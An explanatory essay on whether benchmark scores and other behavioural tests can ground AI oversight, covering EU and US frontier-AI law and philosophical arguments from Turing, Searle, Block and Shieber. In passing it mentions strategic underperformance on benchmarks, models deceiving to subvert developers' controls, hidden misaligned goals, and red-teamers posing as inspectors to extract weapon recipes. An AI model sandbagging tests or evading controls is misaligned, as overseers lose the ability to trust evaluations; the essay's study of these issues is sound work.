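# Can Behavioural Proxies Such as Benchmark Scores Ground the Oversight of AI Systems?

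## What is a behavioural proxy, and where does oversight rest on one?

A behavioural proxy is a measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour, used in place of a property that nobody can observe directly. The most familiar example is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, customers and governments use benchmarks to compare systems. If one model answers 90% of a set of physics questions correctly and another answers 60%, people usually conclude that the higher scorer knows more physics. They are using the percentage as a proxy for competence in physics, which is what they care about.

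AI oversight, in which people or institutions check a system and can restrict, correct or stop it, relies heavily on such measurements, largely for practical reasons. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists of billions of numbers that an automated training process adjusts, and nobody can yet predict in general from those numbers what the model will do. Testers can, however, give the model a task and look at the result. Behavioural evidence is evidence that comes only from what a system outputs or does, in tests or in ordinary use. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the benchmark score as "a governance instrument", because companies report it in press releases, regulatory filings cite it, and the public uses it to rank rival systems.

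### A chemistry test

Suppose a laboratory fears that its new model could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. Regulators share this fear. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the European Union's AI law, lists lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as one form of "systemic risk" from a model. The laboratory cannot measure the danger directly, because it would have to ask novices to build the weapon. So its chemists write 200 multiple-choice questions on the relevant reactions, ingredients and handling problems, and run the model on them. Suppose the model gets 164 right, or 82%.

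The 82% now stands in for "could help a novice cause harm", but that inference can fail in several ways. A model that picks the correct option out of four may not produce the same answer when no options are given. A model that knows the chemistry may explain it in a way that only a chemist could follow. Or the novice may follow the explanation but learn nothing that a library book would not have taught. Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

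Some tests come closer to the harm than a multiple-choice exam does. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to draw forbidden output from the system, perhaps by posing as a safety inspector who needs the recipe to recognise it. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools and a multi-step goal. They might connect it to a mock chemical supplier and a web browser, and ask it to plan a purchase that would not attract attention. "Evaluation" is the general word for any structured test of a system, including benchmarks, red-teaming and agent tasks. All of these still yield proxies, since a mock supplier differs from a real one and a red team may give up sooner than a determined poisoner would.

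Esposito and Zhang put the gap between score and property into a short equation:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the published score, q is the quality that nobody observes, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise, and B is what they call benchmark validity. In their model B affects only the noise, which adds σ²/B² to the variance of the score, where σ² is the variance of ε. Halving B therefore quadruples the variance due to noise. If most of the chemistry questions are so easy that every recent model answers them correctly, B is low and small differences between models' scores mean little. If instead the questions leaked onto the internet and the model was trained on them, the resulting bias is part of ξ, and raising B will not remove it. A laboratory that sees only the 82% cannot tell how much of it comes from q and how much from ξ.

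The equation also assumes that there is a suitable q for the score to track. Esposito and Zhang let q stand for capability, reliability, safety or some mixture. That is harmless in an economic model of who pays for good tests, but an overseer has to decide which property the test was meant to measure.

### What a system can do, what it will do, and whether it comprehends

For the laboratory in the example, a question about capability would be whether the model could produce a usable procedure if skilled people tried hard to get one out of it, an effort researchers call elicitation. Whether the model will produce the procedure when a member of the public asks, or without anyone asking, is a separate question, because a model may know the chemistry and refuse to share it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that training on human feedback can leave a model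 capable of problematic output that it does not normally give, and that a user can undo the restraint by retraining the model. A laboratory that reports a hundred refusals has therefore described how the model behaved under test conditions, which is little evidence of what it knows.

An overseer may also want to know whether the model comprehends any of this. Comprehension means understanding what one says or does, as opposed to producing the right output, though people dispute its exact meaning. A person who scores 82% on the chemistry paper presumably has some grasp of what a poison is and why anyone would fear it. One of the biggest disagreements in this debate is whether we can infer the same about a language model from its score.

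Claims about a system also differ in the evidence they need. A presence claim is a claim that a system can or does do something, and one clear instance can establish it. If a red-teamer extracts a complete procedure from a model and independent chemists confirm that it would work, no further evidence is needed that the model can produce such a procedure. An absence claim is a claim that a system cannot or will not do something, or has no hidden aim. No single instance can establish an absence claim, and even two hundred refusals don't show how the system would respond to requests that nobody tried.

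Low scores have the same weakness. If the model had scored 30% on the chemistry paper, it might have been ignorant of chemistry, the testers might have elicited its knowledge badly, or somebody might have wanted the score to be low. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) includes a method for assessing high-impact capabilities, with measures to stop companies from strategically underperforming on the benchmarks. It also recommends an update every six months and a multi-disciplinary expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks.

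Comprehension fits this scheme awkwardly. "The model understands chemistry" has the form of a presence claim, so one clear instance should settle it, but people disagree about what would count as one.

### Oversight and control

Laws and policy papers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use the two terms and proposed a distinction. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while the system runs to prevent failures. A filter that blocks any answer containing a synthesis route is one example. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. This would include an incident report about an answer that got past the filter.

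Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming as oversight, even though it happens before release, because a red team finds problems and leaves someone else to fix them. They add that preventative oversight of this kind always needs control to complete it. The same applies to every proxy discussed here. Even a chemistry test with perfect construct validity protects nobody until a person with authority installs the filter or holds back the model. In policy, "oversight" commonly means checking a system while having the power to restrict or stop it, which covers both oversight and control in their sense.

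They also set conditions for oversight. The essential one is the ability to detect failures. The overseer must also understand the system well enough to check it meaningfully, which means understanding its design, its components and how these respond to change, as well as its outputs. This requirement applies to the human overseer and is easily confused with a requirement that the system understand chemistry. They consider a developer's claims indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing" if the developer cannot explain and document how its supervision addresses a given risk.

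### Where the law relies on tests

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models can do a wide range of tasks, and their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Evaluators are to judge these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

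Article 51 also contains a shortcut, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). This figure is a proxy too, but not a behavioural one, because it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model does. The Act directs the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and adjust the thresholds as the technology changes. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This is in effect a legal definition of a proxy, but the recital leaves open the empirical question of whether any existing benchmark predicts that well.

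Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which in practice means red-teaming and similar methods. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Until a European standard exists, the provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

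In the United States, the states have legislated first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models have heavier duties if their annual revenues exceed $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

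Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One route to it is "expert-level assistance" in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The California Legislature excluded information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, which is the same issue as the library-book problem in the chemistry example. Another route is a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control, which concerns what the model will do more than what it knows. Developers must report a model's use of deception to subvert their controls as an incident only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

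Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which repeats California's definitions and framework duties almost word for word. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The requirements are not yet in force. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit rules a year later.

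The Illinois General Assembly asks the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework section, and to assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to retest the model. On that wording, a developer could apparently pass the audit with a chemistry test that measures the wrong thing, as long as it had published its procedure and followed it.

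### From a score to a duty

Both states leave the choice of tests and passing marks to the developer, who sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it commits in advance to extra precautions. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer defines these thresholds, assesses models against them, and applies mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments. It must also describe how the developer reviews the assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

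In the chemistry case, the framework might define the threshold as the ability to give a novice expert-level help with a chemical weapon. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the developer adds an indicator: a model that scores above 75% on the 200 questions counts as over the threshold unless further testing shows otherwise. The new model scores 82%, so the developer must now take the steps its framework prescribes, such as adding filters, limiting access or delaying the release. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own threshold only broke a promise, but the law now requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft describes amendments that would also have required developers to disclose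 each time a model exceeded a threshold.

The developer acts on a different claim depending on which side of the threshold the score falls. At 82%, it acts on a presence claim, that the model has the dangerous ability. If the test is misleading, the developer adds an unnecessary filter or releases the model late. If the model had scored 60%, the developer would have acted on an absence claim, that the model lacks the ability, and released it without the extra precautions. If the test was misleading in that case, the developer would have sold a model that could help someone make a weapon.

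These provisions refer to capabilities, risks and conduct, but none mentions comprehension. Critics argue that such tests cannot show comprehension, and that an overseer who relies on them accepts a false appearance of it and helps to sustain that appearance. Defenders of the standard view hold that tested behaviour is the practical basis for overseeing AI, as it is for drugs and aircraft.

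## What does the charge of "participating in an illusion" claim?

The phrase "participating in an illusion", as a charge against overseers who rely on test scores, has no identifiable author. Several writers make parts of the case, however, and the parts fit together into an argument of roughly this form:

1. Language models produce the appearance of comprehension.
2. Benchmark scores record only that appearance.
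3. Behaviour cannot establish comprehension.
4. Oversight that rests on scores treats the appearance as real.
5. Therefore the overseer takes part in the illusion.

This is a reconstruction, and none of the critics defends all five steps. Most of them criticise something other than safety testing, so they argue least for the step from scores to oversight (premise 4).

People who make the charge may also mean different things by it. Some mean only that scores do not show comprehension. A bolder critic would add that oversight without comprehension has no basis. Others may mean that officials who use scores strengthen a false belief among the public, whatever the officials think.

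### Is the appearance false?

Nearly everyone agrees that a modern chatbot sounds as if it understands. This appearance is an illusion only if it is false, and the first three premises do not show that it is.

If a museum labels a painting a Rembrandt without checking who painted it, the museum is careless, but its visitors are under an illusion only if someone else painted it. Likewise, if behaviour cannot establish comprehension, an overseer who infers comprehension from a score lacks good evidence for that belief, but the belief might still be true. A critic who calls it an illusion needs separate grounds for thinking that models do not comprehend.

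K. A. Taipale, who directs a policy research centre, offers such grounds in his self-published monograph *On AI Governance*. He calls language models "plausibility machines", meaning statistical engines that developers train to sound plausible rather than to tell the truth. He argues that they "do not think, remember, or know", pointing to their lack of grounding in experience, the randomness in how they produce text, and their lack of any lasting commitment to what they have said. His concern is that people will mistake simulation for understanding and rely on it uncritically, a danger he considers quieter than the familiar fears that AI will rebel or ruthlessly pursue the wrong objective. He expects this danger to grow as models improve, because users have less reason to doubt a system that makes few obvious errors. On this view, a rising benchmark score is no evidence that the danger is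 shrinking.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, reaches a similar verdict from a different starting point. He was replying to a commentary in *Nature* which declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived because language models show enough breadth across subjects and enough depth within them. Salvaggio objects that this relies on functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law takes a further inference. He does not conclude that models are useless, and he thinks the distinction hardly matters for programming, because code either runs or doesn't.

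The Decoder quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls attributing understanding to these systems "one of the most profound illusions of our time". For example, he says, a model can recite the rules of chess but lacks an internal model of the board when it has to play. Part of this evidence is behavioural, which is consistent with premise 3 only if behaviour can count against comprehension but never establish it.

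Other researchers think the flat denial goes too far. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), current models show "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", such as the ability to generalise systematically and reason in several steps, although they lack a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state. On this account, it is a mistake to infer a mind from fluent prose or to infer from next-word prediction that a system has no access to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit AI with even some human-like knowledge. The paper itself is more cautious, holding that some systems may be capable of a form of understanding but that their outputs come mainly from pattern processing.

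So no one has shown enough to justify the word "illusion." A charge of unwarranted belief is easier to defend, and it is close to what the most careful critic argues.

### Scores do not show comprehension

This version of the charge claims only that a system without comprehension could have earned the same score. It doesn't depend on proof that models lack comprehension or on any view about oversight.

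In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) traces the problem to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a conversation test that a machine passes if the questioner cannot tell it from a person. Konigsberg reads this as a decision about evidence, though most accounts present it as a practical shortcut. If behaviour is sufficient for calling a system intelligent, its inner workings become irrelevant. He argues that later benchmarks inherited this rule. The rule did little harm in the days of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because nobody claimed that the machine understood chess. But a language model can sit exams in law, medicine and mathematics, and people are much more tempted to read its results as a sign of general intelligence.

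Turing's reply to this kind of objection was that we cannot inspect other people's minds either. Konigsberg answers that we know more about people than their behaviour. When someone says she is in pain, we know that she has a nervous system like ours and that she learned the word through her own injuries. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) applies the same thought to the bar exam. A law student needs understanding to pass, and that understanding carries over to legal practice, but the exam's designers never had to consider a candidate that could produce correct-looking answers in some other way.

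Konigsberg also states the argument formally. Let o be an output, and let M(o) be the set of mechanisms that could have produced it. A tester sees o but not which member of M(o) produced it. The model in the chemistry example gets the mark for picking the right reagent whether it worked through the reaction, saw the question in training, or picked up on a pattern in how the examiners phrase correct options.

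He is right about a single answer. Over a whole test, though, the tester sees many outputs, o₁ to oₙ, and if one mechanism produced them all, it must belong to the intersection

M(o₁) ∩ M(o₂) ∩ … ∩ M(oₙ)

A well-chosen question shrinks this set, as in Konigsberg's best example. Researchers took school mathematics problems that models solved well and added an irrelevant sentence to each, such as one about books on a shelf in a problem about the price of apples. The scores of GPT-3.5 and other 2023 models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. A system that understood the arithmetic should have ignored the books, so the result is evidence that these models did not understand it.

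In such experiments the researchers only changed the questions and marked the answers, which is behavioural evidence on any ordinary definition, though Konigsberg describes the experiments as a move beyond the behavioural framework. An experiment that he holds up as a model from psychology also relied on behavioural evidence. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. Response times rose by roughly one second for every 60 degrees of rotation between the drawings, which suggested that people were turning the figure in their minds. His examples are therefore a stronger argument against trusting a bare score than against behavioural evidence as such.

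A weaker version of his general point still holds. However many questions the testers add, some mechanism without comprehension may still account for all the answers. Ned Block's imagined lookup table and John Searle's Chinese Room are meant to show this. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, likewise sees hard limits to what behaviour can reveal about intelligence and wants researchers to study the mechanisms instead.

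Konigsberg's most useful distinction for an overseer is between a performance claim and a construct claim. "GPT-4 achieves 86% on MMLU", an exam covering 57 academic subjects, is a performance claim. "GPT-4 demonstrates broad language understanding" is a construct claim, and needs further evidence. A test's name can hide the difference, since the U in MMLU stands for "understanding". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recalls a complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test, and cites headlines announcing that computers had become better than humans at reading. Benchmarks can still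 be useful. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) credits them with giving regulators and developers a shared way to track progress, but denies that they can distinguish calibrated understanding from memorised form.

Konigsberg and Salvaggio also object that the evaluation is circular. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and Konigsberg points out that raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful. Training therefore rewards the appearance of intelligence, so a judge who relies on that appearance is using the criterion the developers trained the model to satisfy. Salvaggio makes the same objection to using one set of tests both to build a system and to evaluate it. The objection is stronger when the score depends on somebody's impression than when the answer is a number or a program that has to run, although a developer can train a model for those tests too.

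Whether this version of the charge succeeds depends on whether any behaviour could show that a system understands, and on what benchmark scores show in practice. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, for example, raises the worry that a model could pass a human exam while misunderstanding the tested concepts in ways no human would.

### Oversight without comprehension is baseless

The charge depends on premise 4, that an overseer who relies on scores is in effect relying on the model's comprehension. The European and American AI laws give this premise little support, since their testing provisions never mention comprehension. A laboratory that withholds a model for producing a working poison recipe makes no assumption about whether the model understands poison.

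Konigsberg gives a reason to think that the assumption is often present anyway. He argues that doctors who use a diagnostic system assume it reasons about symptoms. If it instead matches each patient to similar cases in its training data, it may miss the diagnosis when a patient has a combination of symptoms that no case contains. Whether the system comprehends, or at least genuinely reasons, therefore affects how it will behave with patients unlike those in the test.

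He also concedes that behavioural evaluation suffices if the question is only whether a system performs a task reliably under the test conditions. Untested conditions remain a serious matter for oversight, since a decision to release a model usually rests on absence claims about situations that nobody tried. But the overseer's difficulty there is predicting how the model will behave. Evidence of comprehension might help with that, and so might wider testing or a better account of how the model works.

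The closest scholarly argument to this version concerns people's lack of understanding of the model, rather than the machine's own comprehension. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's performance on safety benchmarks does not indicate how it will perform after deployment, so regulation based on those benchmarks cannot prevent harm. They blame an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

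"Oversight without comprehension" can mean that the overseer lacks comprehension or that the AI system does. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) sharply criticises systems that ask a person only to approve or reject an AI agent's output, because someone who understands nothing about the output can do that. Its example is a coding agent that asks its user to allow a command when the user has no realistic way of judging the consequences in time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a remedy for a similar problem inside laboratories, in which independent auditors would ask developers to explain their contributions without help from AI and could hold up the work if the developers failed. Both papers concern what people understand. The user approving the command would be a poor overseer even if the agent understood the command perfectly, and engineers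 who know a boiler well can oversee it although it understands nothing.

Taipale does not support this version, although he denies that models understand and criticises "superficial alignment or illusory control". He does not ask overseers to wait for a machine that comprehends. He considers trustworthy systems unachievable and wants to make reliance on AI systems responsible instead. This requires that a system be no more persuasive than its context warrants, that its risks be visible, that its failures be limited and recoverable, and that somebody be answerable for them. A machine without comprehension could meet all of these conditions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly argues that because AI agents cannot be accountable as people are, organisations must supply the safeguards from outside. On both accounts, a lack of comprehension makes oversight more necessary.

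The word "illusion" also appears in several related arguments that do not support this one. Taipale's *On Governing Generative AI*, apparently an earlier version of his monograph, lists a chapter titled "The Alignment Illusion: Surface Control Masquerading as Safety". Its summary describes training models to behave well as "important, but insufficient", so the illusion there is one of safety. The current contents list no longer includes that title. The abstract that Taipale published online for the earlier version is labelled "AI Generated Abstract (lightly edited)", so the later prologue is a better guide to his views, although he discloses that he used AI tools to prepare the monograph too.

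The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* argues that safety tests can at best create the illusion that developers have solved the problem of hidden, misaligned goals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns of an "illusion of control" when an institution appoints human overseers who cannot reduce the risk. Someone could accept either criticism and still believe that the model understands every word.

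This version of the charge depends on whether oversight requires understanding or only dependable behaviour. If dependable behaviour is enough, we still need to know how much of it a clean test record can prove.

### Official use of scores strengthens the false belief

Here the charge is a causal claim that the public or its representatives hold a false belief about what AI understands, and that official reliance on scores spreads or strengthens that belief. Salvaggio comes nearest to the language of participation when he writes that if we act as if machines could discern, "we build a world upon simulation". However, he is describing society's general habit of treating AI as a thinking thing, and he doesn't discuss regulators' use of tests.

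In *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, a post for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Turobov (2025) argues that record scores create an "illusion of machine competence", which leads policymakers to think that a system is ready for politically sensitive work. He describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had to judge the United Kingdom's compensation scheme for victims of infected blood as if it sat on a senior political committee. The model recommended sending the regulations back for revision, with timelines, a budget and an impact assessment, instead of adopting them. Turobov thought this recommendation was far outside sensible political judgement.

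One answer from one model, marked by one critic, is thin evidence, and some committee members might have asked for the same revisions. The exercise is also no evidence of what policymakers believe. But it does illustrate that Turobov uses a further test of behaviour to expose the false impression. His remedy is also behavioural testing, with a common core on human rights and institutional reasoning and optional parts for particular countries or institutions. He objects to narrow tests, which he thinks misrepresent competence.

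Writers on the politics of evaluation come closer to the institutional claim. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that evaluations serve at once as marketing, as tools of governance and as evidence for or against regulation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into seeing AI as ever more human-like. Whether official use of benchmarks adds to that effect is an empirical question that depends on whether regulators and developers help create the appearance they measure.

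This version does not depend on premise 4. A regulator may know that a score of 82% in chemistry shows nothing about comprehension, and use it only to decide which safeguards to require. If newspapers then report that a government has certified the model's understanding of chemistry, the regulator has helped to spread that belief without holding it.

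## Can behaviour ever show that a system understands?

The premise that behaviour cannot show that a system understands is much older than language models. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out the arguments for and against it between 1950 and the early 1980s, mostly by imagining machines that nobody had built.

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a test, the imitation game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and he thought it absurd to take these from ordinary usage, because that would settle the question by something like an opinion poll. His critics interpreted passing the test as a sufficient but not necessary condition for thought. Their counterexamples therefore all describe a system that passes but understands nothing.

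### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters. He finds the shapes in the book, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet the man has no idea what the characters mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what this man does, so running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought can be about something.

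The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies, including the systems reply, which holds that the man is only a component and that the whole system of man, book and slips understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can respond that his head would then contain an understanding of Chinese that he can't access, which is odd but not contradictory.

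In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro uses evidence from the brain to support the systems reply. Broca's area processes the structure of sentences without access to their meaning, yet the person understands them. He also cites patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. When experimenters showed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere alone, the patient stood up and walked. Asked why, the patient invented a reason, such as wanting a drink, because the left hemisphere controls speech and had never received the word. Gilestro thinks this evidence refutes Searle's argument. It does refute the inference from "no part understands" to "the whole does not understand", but Searle's outdoor version doesn't use that inference. Nor does the fact that brains understand give us evidence that rulebooks do.

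In the robot reply, the computer has cameras and limbs that connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered by putting the man inside the robot's head, where the camera feed reaches him as more symbols he cannot read. Anyone who makes the robot reply accepts that conversation alone is not enough for understanding, and that the right contact with the world is also needed. Many current models process images and operate tools, so they have some of that contact.

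Searle drew his conclusion about programs without assessing any tests. He held that nothing could produce intentionality unless its causal powers matched the brain's. He accepted that a machine with such powers could think, but offered no way to find out whether a given machine has them. If he is right, a machine with those powers and an ordinary computer could hold the same conversation, and only the first would understand it. Behaviour would then not guarantee understanding, though it could still be evidence of it.

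### A machine that has memorised every conversation

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), reached a similar conclusion without any theory about brains. He began by revising Turing's test, because human judges are unreliable. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges may also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like.

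Block therefore removed the judge. Under his improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" because an intelligent being might be paralysed or might pretend to be stupid. He assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without presupposing intelligence. After making the behavioural definition as strong as he could, he described a machine that satisfies it.

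Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for the full hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

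He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block inferred from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, but he did not require that processing to resemble ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, and we then learned that their psychology worked quite differently from ours. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing disqualifies a system, and he admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" that the machine lacks. A critic who uses his argument against language models must still show that they resemble his machine more than they resemble the Martians.

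A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, and that Block was wrong to look to its processes. This is hard to reconcile with Block's stipulation that every reply is sensible, unless linguistic behaviour involves more than giving sensible replies.

Nobody could build the machine, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible sequences is

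10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, their total capacity would be too small by a factor of 10³²⁰.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so the figure is too high for ordinary talk. English carries roughly 5 bits per word, which gives about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, typical sequences of 100 words. That is still more than 10⁷⁰ for every atom in the observable universe. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark, so that only the judge's words multiply the possibilities, but the same store could then handle conversations only twice as long.

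The arithmetic does not refute Block's argument, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. An overseer, however, tests only machines that exist.

### What limits on size add

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber based his reply, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), on that difference. He agreed with Block that passing the test does not logically imply intelligence, but asked what passing does show if the machine must be small enough to fit inside the universe.

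His argument starts with sampling. Suppose that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it can respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the system only if it copes with more than three-quarters of them. A system without the capacity might get lucky, but Shieber shows that the probability of this is less than

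e^(−ck), where c = (½ − ¾)² / (2 × (1 − ½)) = 1/16

The chance of a lucky pass is at most about 1 in 500 after 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000. Turing also called for repeated trials in a 1952 discussion, and said the jury should sometimes face a real person so that it could not simply answer "machine" every time.

A machine that copes with half of all possible conversations by memorising them needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversations. Shieber took an estimate from physics that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously raised it to 10²⁰⁰. A memoriser of that size could pass a test of at most log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670 bits. At 5 bits per word, that is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

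Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, recalculated in seconds how long a machine could pass a Turing Test using memorized responses. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit from fundamental physics), would last about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older would add less than a second. Allowing for the time a signal takes to cross such a large store reduces the 37 seconds to about 27. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

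So a judge who only reads replies can learn that the machine isn't looking up stored conversations. Block held that a purely behavioural test could not check an internal condition like this. Shieber's calculation shows that it can, if we assume some physics and accept a very small probability of error.

Showing that a system has not memorised its conversations does not yet establish that it understands. Shieber also needs the premise that anything able to converse sensibly without an exponentially large store is intelligent, a premise he adapted from an amendment Block had considered. Someone who thinks language models rely on shallow regularities in text can accept all of Shieber's numbers and still reject that premise.

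The calculation also assumes that the judge may ask anything. Shieber notes that for a fixed set of questions, the storage a memoriser needs grows only in proportion to the number of questions. To memorise the answers to the laboratory's 200 chemistry questions, a system would need to store only 200 letters.

Gilestro applies the argument about size to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released language model from Meta. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times larger. The model cannot have stored all that text word for word, so he concludes that it must have extracted patterns that apply beyond particular examples. That is persuasive for the model as a whole, but it offers little reassurance about any one test, because the model has ample room to memorise a leaked exam. At 100 words each, the 200 chemistry questions would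 occupy around 120 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the model's size.

### Proof and evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that behaviour does not entail understanding with the claim that behaviour is no evidence for it. Block's machine is enough to prove the first claim. The second is much stronger, because a result is evidence for understanding whenever a system that understands is more likely to produce it than one that does not.

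Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this precise. Let U stand for "the system understands" and B for the observed behaviour. Then

P(U | B) / P(not U | B) = [P(B | U) / P(B | not U)] × [P(U) / P(not U)]

A test result multiplies the odds that a model understands by the probability of that result if the model understands, divided by its probability if it does not. Suppose a tester starts at odds of 1 to 4 that a model understands reaction chemistry, and writes a new problem. She thinks a model with understanding would solve it nine times in ten, and one without understanding three times in ten. A correct answer triples the odds to 3 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 43%. A wrong answer divides the odds by seven. If she had instead used an old exam question that both kinds of model would answer correctly nine times in ten, a correct answer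 would have left the odds unchanged.

Block's machine would solve her problem every time, but this hardly affects the calculation. P(B | not U) averages over all the ways a system could lack understanding, weighted by how plausible each one is, and Block's machine gets no weight because it cannot exist.

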